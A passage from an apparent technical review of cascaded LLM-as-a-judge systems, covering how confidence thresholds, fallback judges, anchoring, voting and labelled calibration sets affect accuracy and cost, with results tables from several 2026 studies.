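| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.7% | +0.45 | 14% | 79.6% | −4.44 | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.1% | +0.15 | 79% | 3.7% | −0.37 | 96% |
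| Qwen3.5 27B | 54.8% | +0.30 | 45% | 19.6% | −0.37 | 81% |
| Skywork V2 8B | 76.4% | +2.84 | 22% | 33.7% | −6.67 | 66% |

The cascades starting with GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B lost almost no accuracy, but only because they sent nearly every pair to GPT-6. When the two models judged each pair once, their confidence was a weak guide to which verdicts were correct, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.64 on RewardBench and 0.54 and 0.60 on JudgeBench. The rule therefore kept few of their verdicts. GPT-4.1 mini decided 22 of the 270 JudgeBench pairs, which saved 2% of the fee. PairRM, an older reward model and the eighth judge in the comparison, met the accuracy target only by escalating every pair.

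GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 3 Flash and Skywork saved much more and did well on RewardBench, but their cascades lost a lot of accuracy on JudgeBench. All of the loss comes from pairs the first judge kept, so it can be counted in verdicts. GPT-6 would have got a net 18 more right of the 91 JudgeBench pairs that Skywork kept, 20 of the 171 that GPT-OSS kept, 12 of the 215 that Gemini 3 Flash kept, and 2 of the 95 that Jev kept. Skywork's result is the most striking, because on RewardBench Skywork by itself was more accurate than GPT-6, at 94.0% against 92.5%. A large gap between Skywork's scores for the two answers was a good sign that its verdict was right on ordinary preferences, but a poor one when it had to work out which answer was correct.

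The table does not isolate the quality of each judge's confidence, because each judge also has its own threshold. On JudgeBench, the AUROC of GPT-OSS was 0.757 when it judged each pair once, slightly above Jev's 0.745. Its cascade still lost 7.4 points, but its threshold was 0.70, compared with 0.90 for Jev. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set the thresholds came from JudgeBench, so the easier benchmark had more influence on them. When GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-6 as the fallback, the rule chose 0.70 for Jev too, and Jev's cascade also lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

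Li and colleagues also ran the comparison after seeing Jev's results, and they call it retrospective. With those reservations, Jev was the only one of the eight whose cascade stayed within two points of GPT-6 on both benchmarks while saving at least 30% of the fee on each.

The signal is no longer unique to Jev, though. Li and colleagues also tested 21 decision models with public weights, and six had accuracy within sampling error of Jev's. Among the models with 26 to 31 billion parameters, AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.82 for Jev on the same pooled items. Li and colleagues did not run these models as the first stage of a cascade.

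### Good calibration on a judge that guesses

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) evaluates one of those open models, CLM-v0.1-8B, on six benchmarks. The model represents the question and each candidate answer as vectors and chooses by similarity. Nandakishore fixed the analysis plan before scoring any test items.

CLM was right on 54.9% of RewardBench pairs and 47.5% of JudgeBench pairs, and guessing gives 50% on both. Li and colleagues got 51.7% and 52.9% from the same model on their samples. On HaluEval, CLM gave the same answer to every item.

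The model's raw confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 to 40 percentage points. Nandakishore corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. One constant of about 20, fitted on separate labelled items, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 6 points or less on every benchmark.

The correction calibrated the probabilities, but they were still not very useful. For a choice between two answers, dividing every score by the same constant leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so the AUROC does not change. It was 0.59 on RewardBench, 0.55 on JudgeBench and about 0.5 on HaluEval and RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs that differ in subtle details.

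Nandakishore then put CLM in front of a stronger judge, Qwen3-32B. The threshold was the lowest one at which the cascade kept 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy on the calibration items. The resulting gate escalated between 92% and 100% of cases. As a control, Nandakishore escalated the same share of cases at random:

| Benchmark | Escalated | Cascade accuracy | Random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
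| RewardBench | 93.3% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 92.3% | 81.8% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench | 95.4% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| JudgeBench | 97.9% | 61.5% | 61.3% |

On the other two benchmarks, the gate escalated nearly every case. It did sometimes better and sometimes worse than random escalation, always by less than a point, so CLM's confidence added almost nothing. The operator would pay for CLM on every case and for the stronger judge on nearly all of them.

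CLM also shows that a judge's verdicts can rarely change when the answers swap places, yet this is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. It scores each answer separately, so the order has almost no effect, and its verdict changed on only 0.02% of items. Qwen3-8B, a generative model of similar size, changed its verdict on 21.9% of items but was far more accurate, at 77.8% on RewardBench.

Temperature scaling does not reliably help better judges either. Li and colleagues fitted a separate constant for Jev on each benchmark, using 32 to 64 labelled judgments. On new items, scaling improved the probabilities on HaluEval but worsened them on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

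### Three confidence values for 2,100 decisions

CLM's main problem was its low accuracy. But even an accurate small model can give confidence scores that are too uninformative for a threshold to pick out its errors. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) reports such a case from tests of cascades for marking school mathematics.

The material came from Khan Academy, where an AI asks high-school students to explain their reasoning after they answer a problem. Burleigh took 1,200 of these conversations and seven marking criteria, which gave 2,100 decisions on whether a student had met a criterion. Three experts made each decision, and their majority verdict served as the correct label. A small model from each of three companies then gave its verdict, followed by the probability, from 0 to 100, that the verdict was right. Each company's larger model was the fallback.

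Burleigh measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For each pair, he looked for the cheapest threshold at which the cascade's kappa was within 0.02 of the larger model's.

| Small model and fallback | AUROC | Distinct confidence values | Escalated | Cascade kappa | Fallback kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 |
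| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values in 2,100 decisions. Its average confidence was 0.994 when the experts were unanimous and 0.980 when they were split, although it was wrong on more than 10% of decisions. Three values allow at most four different gates, including one that keeps everything and one that escalates everything. The highest threshold Burleigh tried, 0.99, escalated only 13% of decisions, and none of the thresholds brought the cascade within 0.02 of the larger model.

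The few lower confidence values did identify some hard cases. The model's kappa was 0.25 on the decisions it escalated and 0.83 on those it kept, and the larger model's kappa on the escalated decisions was 0.51. But the confidence values gave no way to choose the next hardest cases.

The Claude pair does differ from the Gemini pair, but by less than it first appears. The Gemini cascade's kappa was 0.026 below its fallback's, a statistically significant loss. The Claude cascade's kappa was 0.017 below its fallback's, which could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of up to 0.039. The stronger evidence for Claude Haiku is that its cascade came that close to the fallback while escalating only 7% of decisions.

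GPT-5.4 nano's high escalation rate is more likely due to its weaker AUROC, and to the larger gap in kappa that escalation had to close, than to underconfidence. Its kappa was 0.093 below its fallback's, while Claude Haiku's was only 0.036 below. Burleigh attributes the high rate to underconfidence because the model's stated probabilities were lower than its accuracy. But he fitted the threshold to the same data, and a fitted threshold moves down when all the confidences are too low.

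These AUROCs also depend on the quality of the labels. Claude Haiku's AUROC was 0.876 on decisions where all three experts agreed, but 0.620 on the 213 where they split two to one. Some of its apparent errors on the split decisions may be reasonable readings of ambiguous conversations. An operator who measures a gate on noisy labels will tend to underrate it.

### Doubt that a stronger judge can resolve

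Low confidence identifies cases the first judge may have got wrong, but a cascade gains only from the errors that the fallback corrects. On the 214 items where Jev's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 corrected 63 of Jev's 96 errors, but the accuracies Li and colleagues report imply that it also got about 32 items wrong that Jev had got right. The net gain was about 31 correct verdicts for 214 calls to GPT-6.

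*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate designed with this distinction in mind. The first judge is a reward model that compares two answers. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, which takes so many comparisons that sending them all to a strong LLM judge would be too slow.

Such a model can be unsure for two reasons. The two answers may be about equally good, and then people would also disagree and a stronger judge may not help. Or the pair may be unlike the model's training data, in which case a judge with broader knowledge could do better. Xu and colleagues measured the second kind of uncertainty by how far a pair's internal representation lay from those of the training examples, and sent pairs whose distance exceeded a threshold to the LLM judge.

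The reward model's accuracy fell as this measure rose, on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. With the same number of calls to the LLM judge, the gate gave more accurate preferences than random escalation, and training with the gate produced better chatbots. Reward models can therefore work as first judges, at least when their uncertainty estimates reflect how unfamiliar the material is and not only how close two scores are.

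Another option is to predict the gain from escalating a question. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, trained a small classifier to recognise questions that the small model would get wrong and the large one right. The classifier used signals from the small model's internal layers and an estimate of the large model's confidence. A separate tiny model made that estimate from the question alone, so the large model did not have to run. On multiple-choice questions, with Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, the method reduced the number of escalated questions by up to 42.5%.

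The models are old, and the evidence for the idea is mixed. Warren and Dras note that an earlier attempt on image classifiers estimated both models' confidence from the small model's output, but did little better than using the small model's confidence alone. The method also needs training examples that both models have answered, while a confidence threshold needs only enough labelled cases to set one number.

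## What happens to a case that is passed on

When a case reaches the fallback judge, it already has a verdict from the first judge. The pipeline can discard that verdict, show it to the fallback judge, or combine it with the fallback judge's verdict. This choice determines which errors the fallback judge can correct.

### A fresh verdict that replaces the first

In the simplest design, used in the earlier examples, the fallback judges the case afresh and its verdict is final. The operator pays for both calls on an escalated case and waits longer, because the calls run one after the other. When Li and colleagues ran their cascade live on 510 pairs, the median time was 0.18 seconds for pairs that Jev decided and 2.50 seconds for pairs passed on to GPT-6. GPT-6 alone took 2.10 seconds.

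The fallback can repair any error that it does not make itself. Li and colleagues counted these errors on the 350 JudgeBench pairs:

| | GPT-6 right | GPT-6 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev right | 266 | 9 | 275 |
| Jev wrong | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 326 | 24 | 350 |

Sending every pair to GPT-6 corrects 60 of Jev's 75 errors and adds 9 new ones, raising accuracy from 78.6% to 93.1%. A hypothetical oracle that always picks the right judge when either is right would get 335 pairs right, or 95.7%. Both judges chose the wrong answer on the other 15 pairs, so no rule for combining their two verdicts can correct those.

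A replacement cascade could therefore beat GPT-6 by at most 2.6 points here, and only if it kept Jev's verdict on all nine pairs that GPT-6 gets wrong and Jev gets right. Jev's confidence was not precise enough for that, and the cascade matched GPT-6 only at a threshold of 0.99, which escalated 90% of the pairs. Jev may also be right on fewer than nine of these pairs, because a member of the research team who judged the 69 disputed pairs without seeing the labels sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

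Replacement has more to gain on RewardBench, where the two judges' errors are more evenly split. Jev was right on 60 pairs that GPT-6 missed, and GPT-6 was right on 54 that Jev missed. An oracle that picked the correct verdict whenever either judge had it would reach about 96.5%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6, so there is room for the cascade's small gain over its fallback.

Replacing the first judge's rating can also do harm if the fallback is the weaker judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades that started with Decider, a decision model from Perplexity, and escalated to ordinary LLM judges. On ratings of essays by language learners, the best fallback, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the right rating on 9.4% of the cases that Decider got wrong and 52.8% of those that Decider got right. Escalating a correct rating would therefore have made it wrong nearly half the time. Gemini was the weaker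 judge on this task even though it costs far more than Decider.

### Showing the fallback the first verdict

The operator can instead give the fallback the first judge's verdict, and perhaps its reasons, along with the case. The fallback still decides, and the cost rises only by a few words of input. The first verdict carries information, since Jev was right on 67.7% of the 1,106 items on which its confidence was below 0.9. But a fallback that leans towards the first verdict will tend to repeat its errors, which the second call is meant to correct. Li and colleagues did not test this design.

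Experiments on anchoring, in which a number seen earlier biases a later judgment, suggest that the risk is serious. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it gave no information about the text.

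Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while one Llama model's scores barely changed. The note changed several things at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number. In a classification task from industry, showing an incorrect earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and flipped 10.18% of correct judgements to the wrong label. In the scoring task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect, though the warning helped on the industry data.

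On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrects 60 of Jev's errors when it judges afresh. If seeing Jev's wrong verdicts blocked 48% of those corrections, it would correct 31. Even if seeing Jev's right verdicts prevented all nine errors that GPT-6 makes on pairs Jev judged correctly, GPT-6 would be right on 306 pairs, or 87.4%, compared with 93.1% when it judges afresh. This is only an illustration, because the 48% comes from a different task and a real first verdict, unlike the labels in that experiment, is right more often than not. Still, an operator who wants to show the fallback the first verdict should test it with and without that verdict on labelled cases.

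### Averaging and voting

A third option is to have the fallback judge the case from scratch and then average the two judges' probabilities. This costs nothing extra, since the operator has already paid for both verdicts. In the museum example, the first judge gave "supported" a probability of 0.72. The fallback gave "not supported" 0.81, which leaves 0.19 for "supported". The average for "supported" is 0.455, so the final verdict is "not supported". If the fallback had given "not supported" only 0.65, the average would have been 0.535 and the final verdict would have been "supported".

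If a cascade averages the two judges' probabilities with equal weights and there are two possible answers, the result is always the more confident judge's answer. Averaging can therefore keep some of the first judge's correct answers when the fallback is wrong, whereas always using the fallback's answer cannot. It can also lose some of the fallback's corrections. The probabilities must mean the same thing for both judges, because a judge that overstates its confidence will decide too many cases. Calibration therefore matters even when the operator has fitted the threshold to labelled cases.

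Two votes can tie, so a majority vote needs at least three judges, on every case or only on escalated ones. How much the extra votes help depends on how far the judges' errors coincide. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding judges with similarly correlated errors cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation. That limit is about 4.8 for the first panel and 2.6 for the second.

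Repeating one model is worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of identical Qwen3 judges, so extra votes added almost nothing. Judges from different model families also made correlated errors when they shared a prompt. Hossain and colleagues also found that the best voting rule depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. They advise using a small set of trusted examples to choose the rule.

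### Several judges, with another to settle disagreements

Another design has several judges decide every case independently and calls in a further judge only when they disagree. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune used it in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) to find out why AI coding agents submit faulty programs. They collected 249 programs for finite element analysis, a method for computing how structures behave under load. The agents had checked each program before submitting it, but every program failed an independent evaluation. The judges labeled what was wrong with the agents' checks, using six categories that could overlap.

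GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 labelled every case. In 104 cases their labels were identical and became final. The other 145 went to GPT-6 Astra, the model that Li and colleagues used as their fallback. Astra read the original material and all the labels and reasons, with the judges' names hidden. It was instructed to reassess the evidence rather than take a majority vote or defer to any judge, and it could add labels that all three judges had missed.

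An adjudicator can repair more than a vote can, but only in disputed cases. If all three judges give identical labels, any error in those labels becomes final without review. The design also needs more model calls. It took 747 first-round judgements and 145 adjudications, or 3.6 calls per case, where GPT-6 Astra alone would have needed one. It escalated 58% of cases, partly because a single differing label was enough to send a case on.

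Each of the six categories was more common in the final labels than in the three judges' own. Inadequate test coverage, for example, rose from 68.1% to 73.1%. On balance, the adjudicator, GPT-6 Astra, added labels or upheld contested ones more often than it removed them. Hamdi and colleagues did not compare the final labels with human ones, so it is unclear whether this made the labels more accurate. The instruction not to defer may not have been enough, since a warning helped little in the anchoring experiment.

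### A second judge that can only lower a grade

If the first judge errs mostly in one direction, the second can review only that kind of verdict. The organisers of the WorkRB challenge, a competition for systems that match job advertisements to skills, did this to build their answer key. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) describes how an LLM judge graded 4.3 million pairs. Each pair consisted of a query, usually a sentence from an advertisement, and a skill from ESCO, the EU's catalogue of skills.

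The judge answered up to four yes-or-no questions about each pair:

1. Does the skill belong to the same occupational field as the sentence?
2. Does the sentence mention or imply the activity?
3. Is the skill specific and central enough?
4. Does it mean the same as a skill that a human annotator had already chosen?

Each pair's grade, from 0 to 4, was the number of yeses before the first "no". A second judge from another model family repeated questions 3 and 4 for test pairs that had passed the first two. A "yes" counted only if both judges gave it, so the second judge could lower a grade of 3 or 4 but never raise any grade. It re-examined 31,557 pairs and lowered the grades of 6,449 (20%), using about 46,000 extra calls, roughly 1% of the first judge's total.

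The second model had few cases to review because high grades are rare. It could remove a high grade but not add one, just as the later stages of the face detector can overturn a "face" but cannot restore a rejected window. The reviewing model does not need to be stronger than the first judge. Here it had 26 billion parameters and the first judge had 80 billion. A smaller judge can still remove unjustified high grades if its errors differ from the first judge's, but it may also remove some justified ones.

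There is little evidence that the demotions improved the grades. A human expert regraded 280 test pairs without seeing the judges' grades and found those grades too generous on 29% and too strict on 12%. Claude Opus 4.8 found them too generous on 47%, and the bias was about the same in the validation data, which had no second judge. But the organisers had also changed the prompt for question 3, and the check treated grades 3 and 4 as one, so it could not detect demotions from 4 to 3. The second judge could not correct the grades of pairs that the first had stopped too early.

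### Escalation against a better first judge

An operator can try to improve the first judge before paying for a second. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2. Each prompt came with four answers, which the judge scored separately from 1 to 10. The judge was right only if it scored the best answer above the other three, so a tie for first place counted as an error.

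They tried two simple improvements. One was to score each answer eight times and average the results. The other was to add a sentence to the prompt about what matters in that category, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer in mathematics.

Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 mini score each answer eight times and treated the spread of its scores as a sign of uncertainty. They tested three ways to use the spread for escalation to the full GPT-5.4. One replaced the mini model's average score with the full model's when the spread exceeded a threshold. Another blended the two averages, giving the full model more weight as the spread grew. The third used the spread to decide how many times to call the full model.

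| Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores and added sentence | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores and added sentence | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores and added sentence | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| Escalation, blended averages | 80.2% | 6.1 |
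| Escalation, varying number of calls | 74.9% | 1.6 |

The two escalation results come from only about 343 held-out prompts, with margins of error of more than four points either way, but neither comes close to justifying the cost of escalating. Replacing averages above a threshold did no better. Most thresholds between using only the mini model and using only the full one added cost with little gain in accuracy.

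Part of the reason is that the spread of scores barely indicated errors, with an AUROC of 0.60. The pipeline also escalated single answers instead of whole cases, which is unusual, and a new score for one answer out of four rarely changes which one comes first. There was little to gain from escalating, because eight scores from the mini model were already within 2.3 points of eight from the full model. Claude Haiku beat them both. These results do not rule out a benefit from sending a whole case to a clearly stronger judge.

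Identical judges add almost nothing to a vote, but repeated scoring helps, largely because it reduces ties. GPT-5.4 gave tied scores on 20.4% of prompts when it scored each answer once, and on 4.5% when eight scores were averaged. A judge that picks one of two answers produces few ties, so repeating it is likely to help less.

### Disagreement or confidence as the trigger

Most of these designs can escalate either when one judge is unsure or when several judges disagree. Detecting disagreement takes at least two calls on every case. If a cheap call costs 1 unit and the fallback 20, running two cheap judges instead of one lowers the break-even escalation rate only from 95% to 90%. With three expensive judges, as in the finite element study, checking for disagreement costs more than the call it is meant to avoid.

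Judges can agree on a wrong answer, which is the larger problem. Jev and GPT-6 agreed on 281 JudgeBench pairs, and 15 of those verdicts were wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Voting cannot produce the right answer on those 51 items, and a rule that passes on cases when judges disagree can catch one only if the judges chose different wrong answers.

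Confidence can reveal some shared errors, because a judge may have low confidence in a wrong verdict that other judges would also give. GPT-6 repeated 33 of the errors that Jev made with confidence below 0.6. A confidence threshold escalates those cases, so a human reviewer at a later stage could still catch the errors, though in some cases the label may be wrong instead of the verdict. A check for disagreement between Jev and GPT-6 would have accepted all 33 verdicts.

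Disagreement is more useful when the first judge's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. A single model can be tested for disagreement by showing it the two answers in both orders and checking whether its verdict changes. This test added little for Jev, whose confidence was low on nearly all the pairs where its verdict changed. Qwen3.5 27B was often confident on such pairs, so the second call exposed errors that a confidence threshold would have accepted.

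## Choosing one threshold from labelled cases

When a cascade escalates cases based on the judge's confidence, the operator must choose a threshold. If the cost of a wrong verdict is known, a short calculation gives the threshold. Usually this cost is unknown, so the operator decides how much accuracy the cascade may lose and uses labelled cases to find a threshold that stays within that limit.

### When a wrong verdict has a known price

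Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may reject a case instead of classifying it. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Chow's recogniser abstains when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from rejecting. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of taking the action with the lowest expected loss, even if that means acting against the more likely answer. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

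A cascade has two possible actions, keeping the first judge's verdict or escalating the case. Let L be the loss from a wrong verdict, q the first judge's calibrated confidence, c₂ the fallback's price and a₂ its accuracy on escalated cases. Keeping the verdict costs (1 − q) × L on average. Escalating costs the fee plus the expected loss from the fallback's own mistakes, c₂ + (1 − a₂) × L. The operator has already paid the first judge, so that fee doesn't matter. Keeping is at least as good when

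(1 − q) × L ≤ c₂ + (1 − a₂) × L

and dividing by L and rearranging gives the threshold:

q ≥ a₂ − c₂/L

If the fallback never errs, this becomes q ≥ 1 − c₂/L, which is Chow's rule with the fallback's fee as the cost of rejecting.

In the museum chatbot example, suppose a wrong verdict costs the museum $0.50 in staff time, a GPT-6 verdict costs $0.012, and GPT-6 is right on 84% of escalated cases. The threshold is then 0.84 − 0.012/0.50 = 0.816. The first judge's verdict on the Thursday opening time had a confidence of 0.72. Keeping it would cost 0.28 × $0.50 = $0.14 on average, and escalating it would cost $0.012 + 0.16 × $0.50 = $0.092, so the case goes to GPT-6. If a wrong verdict cost only $0.05, the threshold would be 0.60 and the museum would keep the verdict. If a wrong verdict cost less than about $0.035, the museum would escalate nothing, because the threshold would be below 0.5,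 the lowest possible confidence for a verdict between two answers.

Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. A well-known dataset on bank loans sets the cost of refusing a good customer at 1 and the cost of refusing a bad one at 0, although the bank has the same amount of cash in both cases. The equivalent mistake in a cascade is to count the fallback's fee only when the fallback changes the verdict.

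The formula's weak point is that it treats a₂ as constant. The threshold never rises above a₂, which is 0.84 in the museum example, however large L becomes. In the data of Li and colleagues, GPT-6 was right on 75.0% of the items that a threshold of 0.9 escalated, so the formula would keep every Jev verdict with confidence above 0.75. Yet raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 on their 4,850 items sent about 390 more items to GPT-6 and gained about ten correct verdicts for about $4 in extra fees, or 40 cents each. GPT-6 is more accurate on the items where Jev is more confident, so its average accuracy over all escalated items is too low for the ones near the threshold. For this reason, some deferral rules estimate the fallback's accuracy case by case.

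An operator with labelled cases can skip the formula and calculate such prices directly. On these items, a threshold of 0.9 is better than 0.8 if a wrong verdict costs more than about 40 cents. Elkan similarly advises finding the threshold empirically for classifiers that rank cases well but produce poor probabilities.

A cascade may not be worthwhile if mistakes are expensive enough. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* tuned thresholds on 250 labelled questions for cascades ending in a large Qwen3 model. Ignoring delays, sending every question straight to the Qwen3 model generally cost less overall once a mistake cost more than $0.10. However, the cascade that began with the 405-billion-parameter Llama model still cost less in most scenarios, including some where a mistake cost as much as $10,000.

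### When only a tolerance is fixed

Few operators can put a price on a wrong preference verdict. It is easier to decide that the cascade may be, say, two percentage points less accurate than the fallback alone, and then to look for the cheapest threshold that meets this condition. Li and colleagues describe the procedure. The operator runs both judges on a set of labelled cases and simulates the cascade at each threshold on a short list, such as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. For every case, the operator records the difference d between the cascade and the fallback:

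- d = −1 if the cascade keeps a wrong verdict that the fallback would have got right
- d = +1 if it keeps a right verdict that the fallback would have got wrong
- d = 0 otherwise, which includes every escalated case

The average of d is the estimated change in accuracy. The point rule takes the lowest threshold at which this average is at least −0.02. The lower-bound rule is stricter and allows for the small number of labels. It takes the lowest threshold at which

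average of d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n the number of labelled cases. The left side is a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy. If no threshold passes, the operator escalates everything.

Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 the cascade loses two verdicts in 100 labelled pairs and gains none. The average is −0.02, which is exactly the limit, so the threshold passes the point rule. The standard deviation is about 0.141, and the lower bound is −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.141/10 = −0.043. The threshold fails the lower-bound rule because the data are compatible with a loss of 4.3 points. With 100 labels and no gains, one lost verdict also fails, with a bound of −2.6 points. If there are no gains, a threshold needs 133 labels to pass with one lost verdict and about 217 to pass with two.

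The lower-bound rule has a flaw at the other extreme. If the cascade has no losses and no gains, s and the bound are both 0, as if the threshold were certain to be safe. But if the true loss rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no losses in N cases would be 0.98^N, which falls below 5% only at 149 cases. By the same calculation, seeing no losses in 100 cases is still compatible with a loss of almost three points.

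The same arithmetic gives a minimum number of labels for a target error rate. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, accept a threshold only if its results on labelled cases would be unlikely at an error rate above the target. With no errors among N cases and a target rate of α, the condition is (1 − α)ᴺ ≤ δ, where δ is the accepted risk of approving a threshold whose true error rate is above the target. At a 10% risk, N must be at least 45 for a 5% target and 230 for a 1% target. Only cases that the model would decide itself count towards N, so a judge that decides 35% of its cases needs about 130 labelled cases to provide 45.

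### How often the rules break the tolerance

Li and colleagues compared the two rules by simulation. In each of 2,000 draws, they picked labelled pairs at random from the 1,850 RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs, used them to choose a threshold for a cascade from Jev to GPT-6, and scored the cascade on the rest. The table gives the share of draws in which the cascade scored more than two points below GPT-6, along with the median escalation rate and the median fee as a share of GPT-6's.

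| Rule | Labelled pairs | Draws over the tolerance | Escalated | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point rule, one threshold | 96 | 44.0% | 6% | 9% |
| Point rule, one threshold | 384 | 50.0% | 5% | 8% |
| Lower bound, one threshold | 96 | 5.2% | 32% | 42% |
| Lower bound, one threshold | 384 | 2.9% | 13% | 18% |
| Point rule, one threshold per benchmark | 96 | 11.8% | 12% | 26% |
| Point rule, one threshold per benchmark | 384 | 1.6% | 12% | 27% |
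| Lower bound, one threshold per benchmark | 96 | 0.6% | 20% | 34% |
| Lower bound, one threshold per benchmark | 384 | 0.1% | 17% | 36% |

With a single threshold, the point rule exceeded the tolerance in 40% to 50% of draws, and more labels did not help. The rule picks the lowest threshold that passes, so the true loss there tends to be close to the two-point tolerance, and a more precise estimate brings it closer.

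Most of the breaches were small. With 96 labels, the loss exceeded 2.2 points in only a tenth of draws. But nearly all the lost verdicts must come from JudgeBench, because Jev alone is about as accurate as GPT-6 on RewardBench. A loss of two points over the whole pool is 37 verdicts, which would be more than ten points on the 350 JudgeBench pairs. This is why choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark helped both rules.

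Under the lower-bound rule, extra labels mainly save money. With one threshold, going from 96 to 384 labels cut the median fee from 42% of GPT-6's to 18%, a saving of about $2.90 per 1,000 pairs. If a label costs $0.60, the earlier estimate for three human raters, the 288 extra labels cost $173, which the savings recover after about 60,000 pairs. A team that judges a few thousand pairs a year is better off with fewer labels and a stricter threshold.

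The simulation draws the labelled pairs and the test pairs from the same pool, so its results are optimistic for deployments where the cases change over time. It also covers only one pair of judges, though other studies have found the same weakness in simple threshold rules.

Messoudi and Mansar set thresholds for automated filters that allow or block prompts and keep or discard documents. They wanted to limit the share of harmful prompts among those allowed and the share of relevant documents among those discarded. One of their two simple methods set the threshold equal to the target error rate, which is right only if the scores are perfectly calibrated. The other chose the most useful threshold whose observed error rate met the target. On test data, error rates exceeded the target in roughly half of the settings with these simple methods and in 7.8% with the statistical test.

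*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports a similar result for Laya, a small open decision model. The plan, fixed in advance, was to use the lowest threshold at which at most 10% of the kept decisions were wrong. On 1,000 labelled decisions, that threshold was 0.70, with an error rate of 9.2%. On new decisions, the error rate at the same threshold was above 10%.

The 1,000 decisions also contained less information than 1,000 independent ones would, because they came from 200 cases with five questions each, and decisions about the same case tend to be right or wrong together. Nandakishore found that allowing for this made a confidence interval about 1.19 times as wide, equivalent to having about 700 independent decisions. An operator who labels several criteria for each answer should count answers rather than decisions, or at least resample whole answers when calculating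 the bound.

### A threshold that suited the mixture

A pooled calibration set can mislead, as the 4.8-point loss on JudgeBench with GPT-5.6 as the fallback shows. Li and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.70 by the point rule on 96 pairs, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench. On the 1,610 pairs they held back for testing, the cascade was only 0.12 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 and cost 21% as much, so the threshold met the operator's standard.

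The results differed greatly between benchmarks, though. On RewardBench the cascade gained 0.8 points. On JudgeBench it kept 193 of the 270 pairs, and GPT-5.6 would have got a net 13 more of those right. An operator who looked only at the pooled figure would have missed this, and anyone using the verdicts to compare two models on mathematics or code would have had much worse data.

Chance probably contributed too. With 96 pairs, the point rule allows a net loss of only one verdict, because two would be 2.1%, which is over the limit. A single pair can therefore determine whether a threshold passes. GPT-5.6 is only slightly more accurate than GPT-6 on these benchmarks, but the rule gave a threshold of 0.70 for GPT-5.6 and 0.90 for GPT-6. Differences between the judges are unlikely to explain all of that gap.

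### A live test on two new workloads

All these results come from benchmarks that Li and colleagues had already analysed. They then tested the lower-bound rule on new material, fixing the whole procedure before running any model on it. They chose two workloads on which Jev is weak, to see whether the rule would escalate enough cases.

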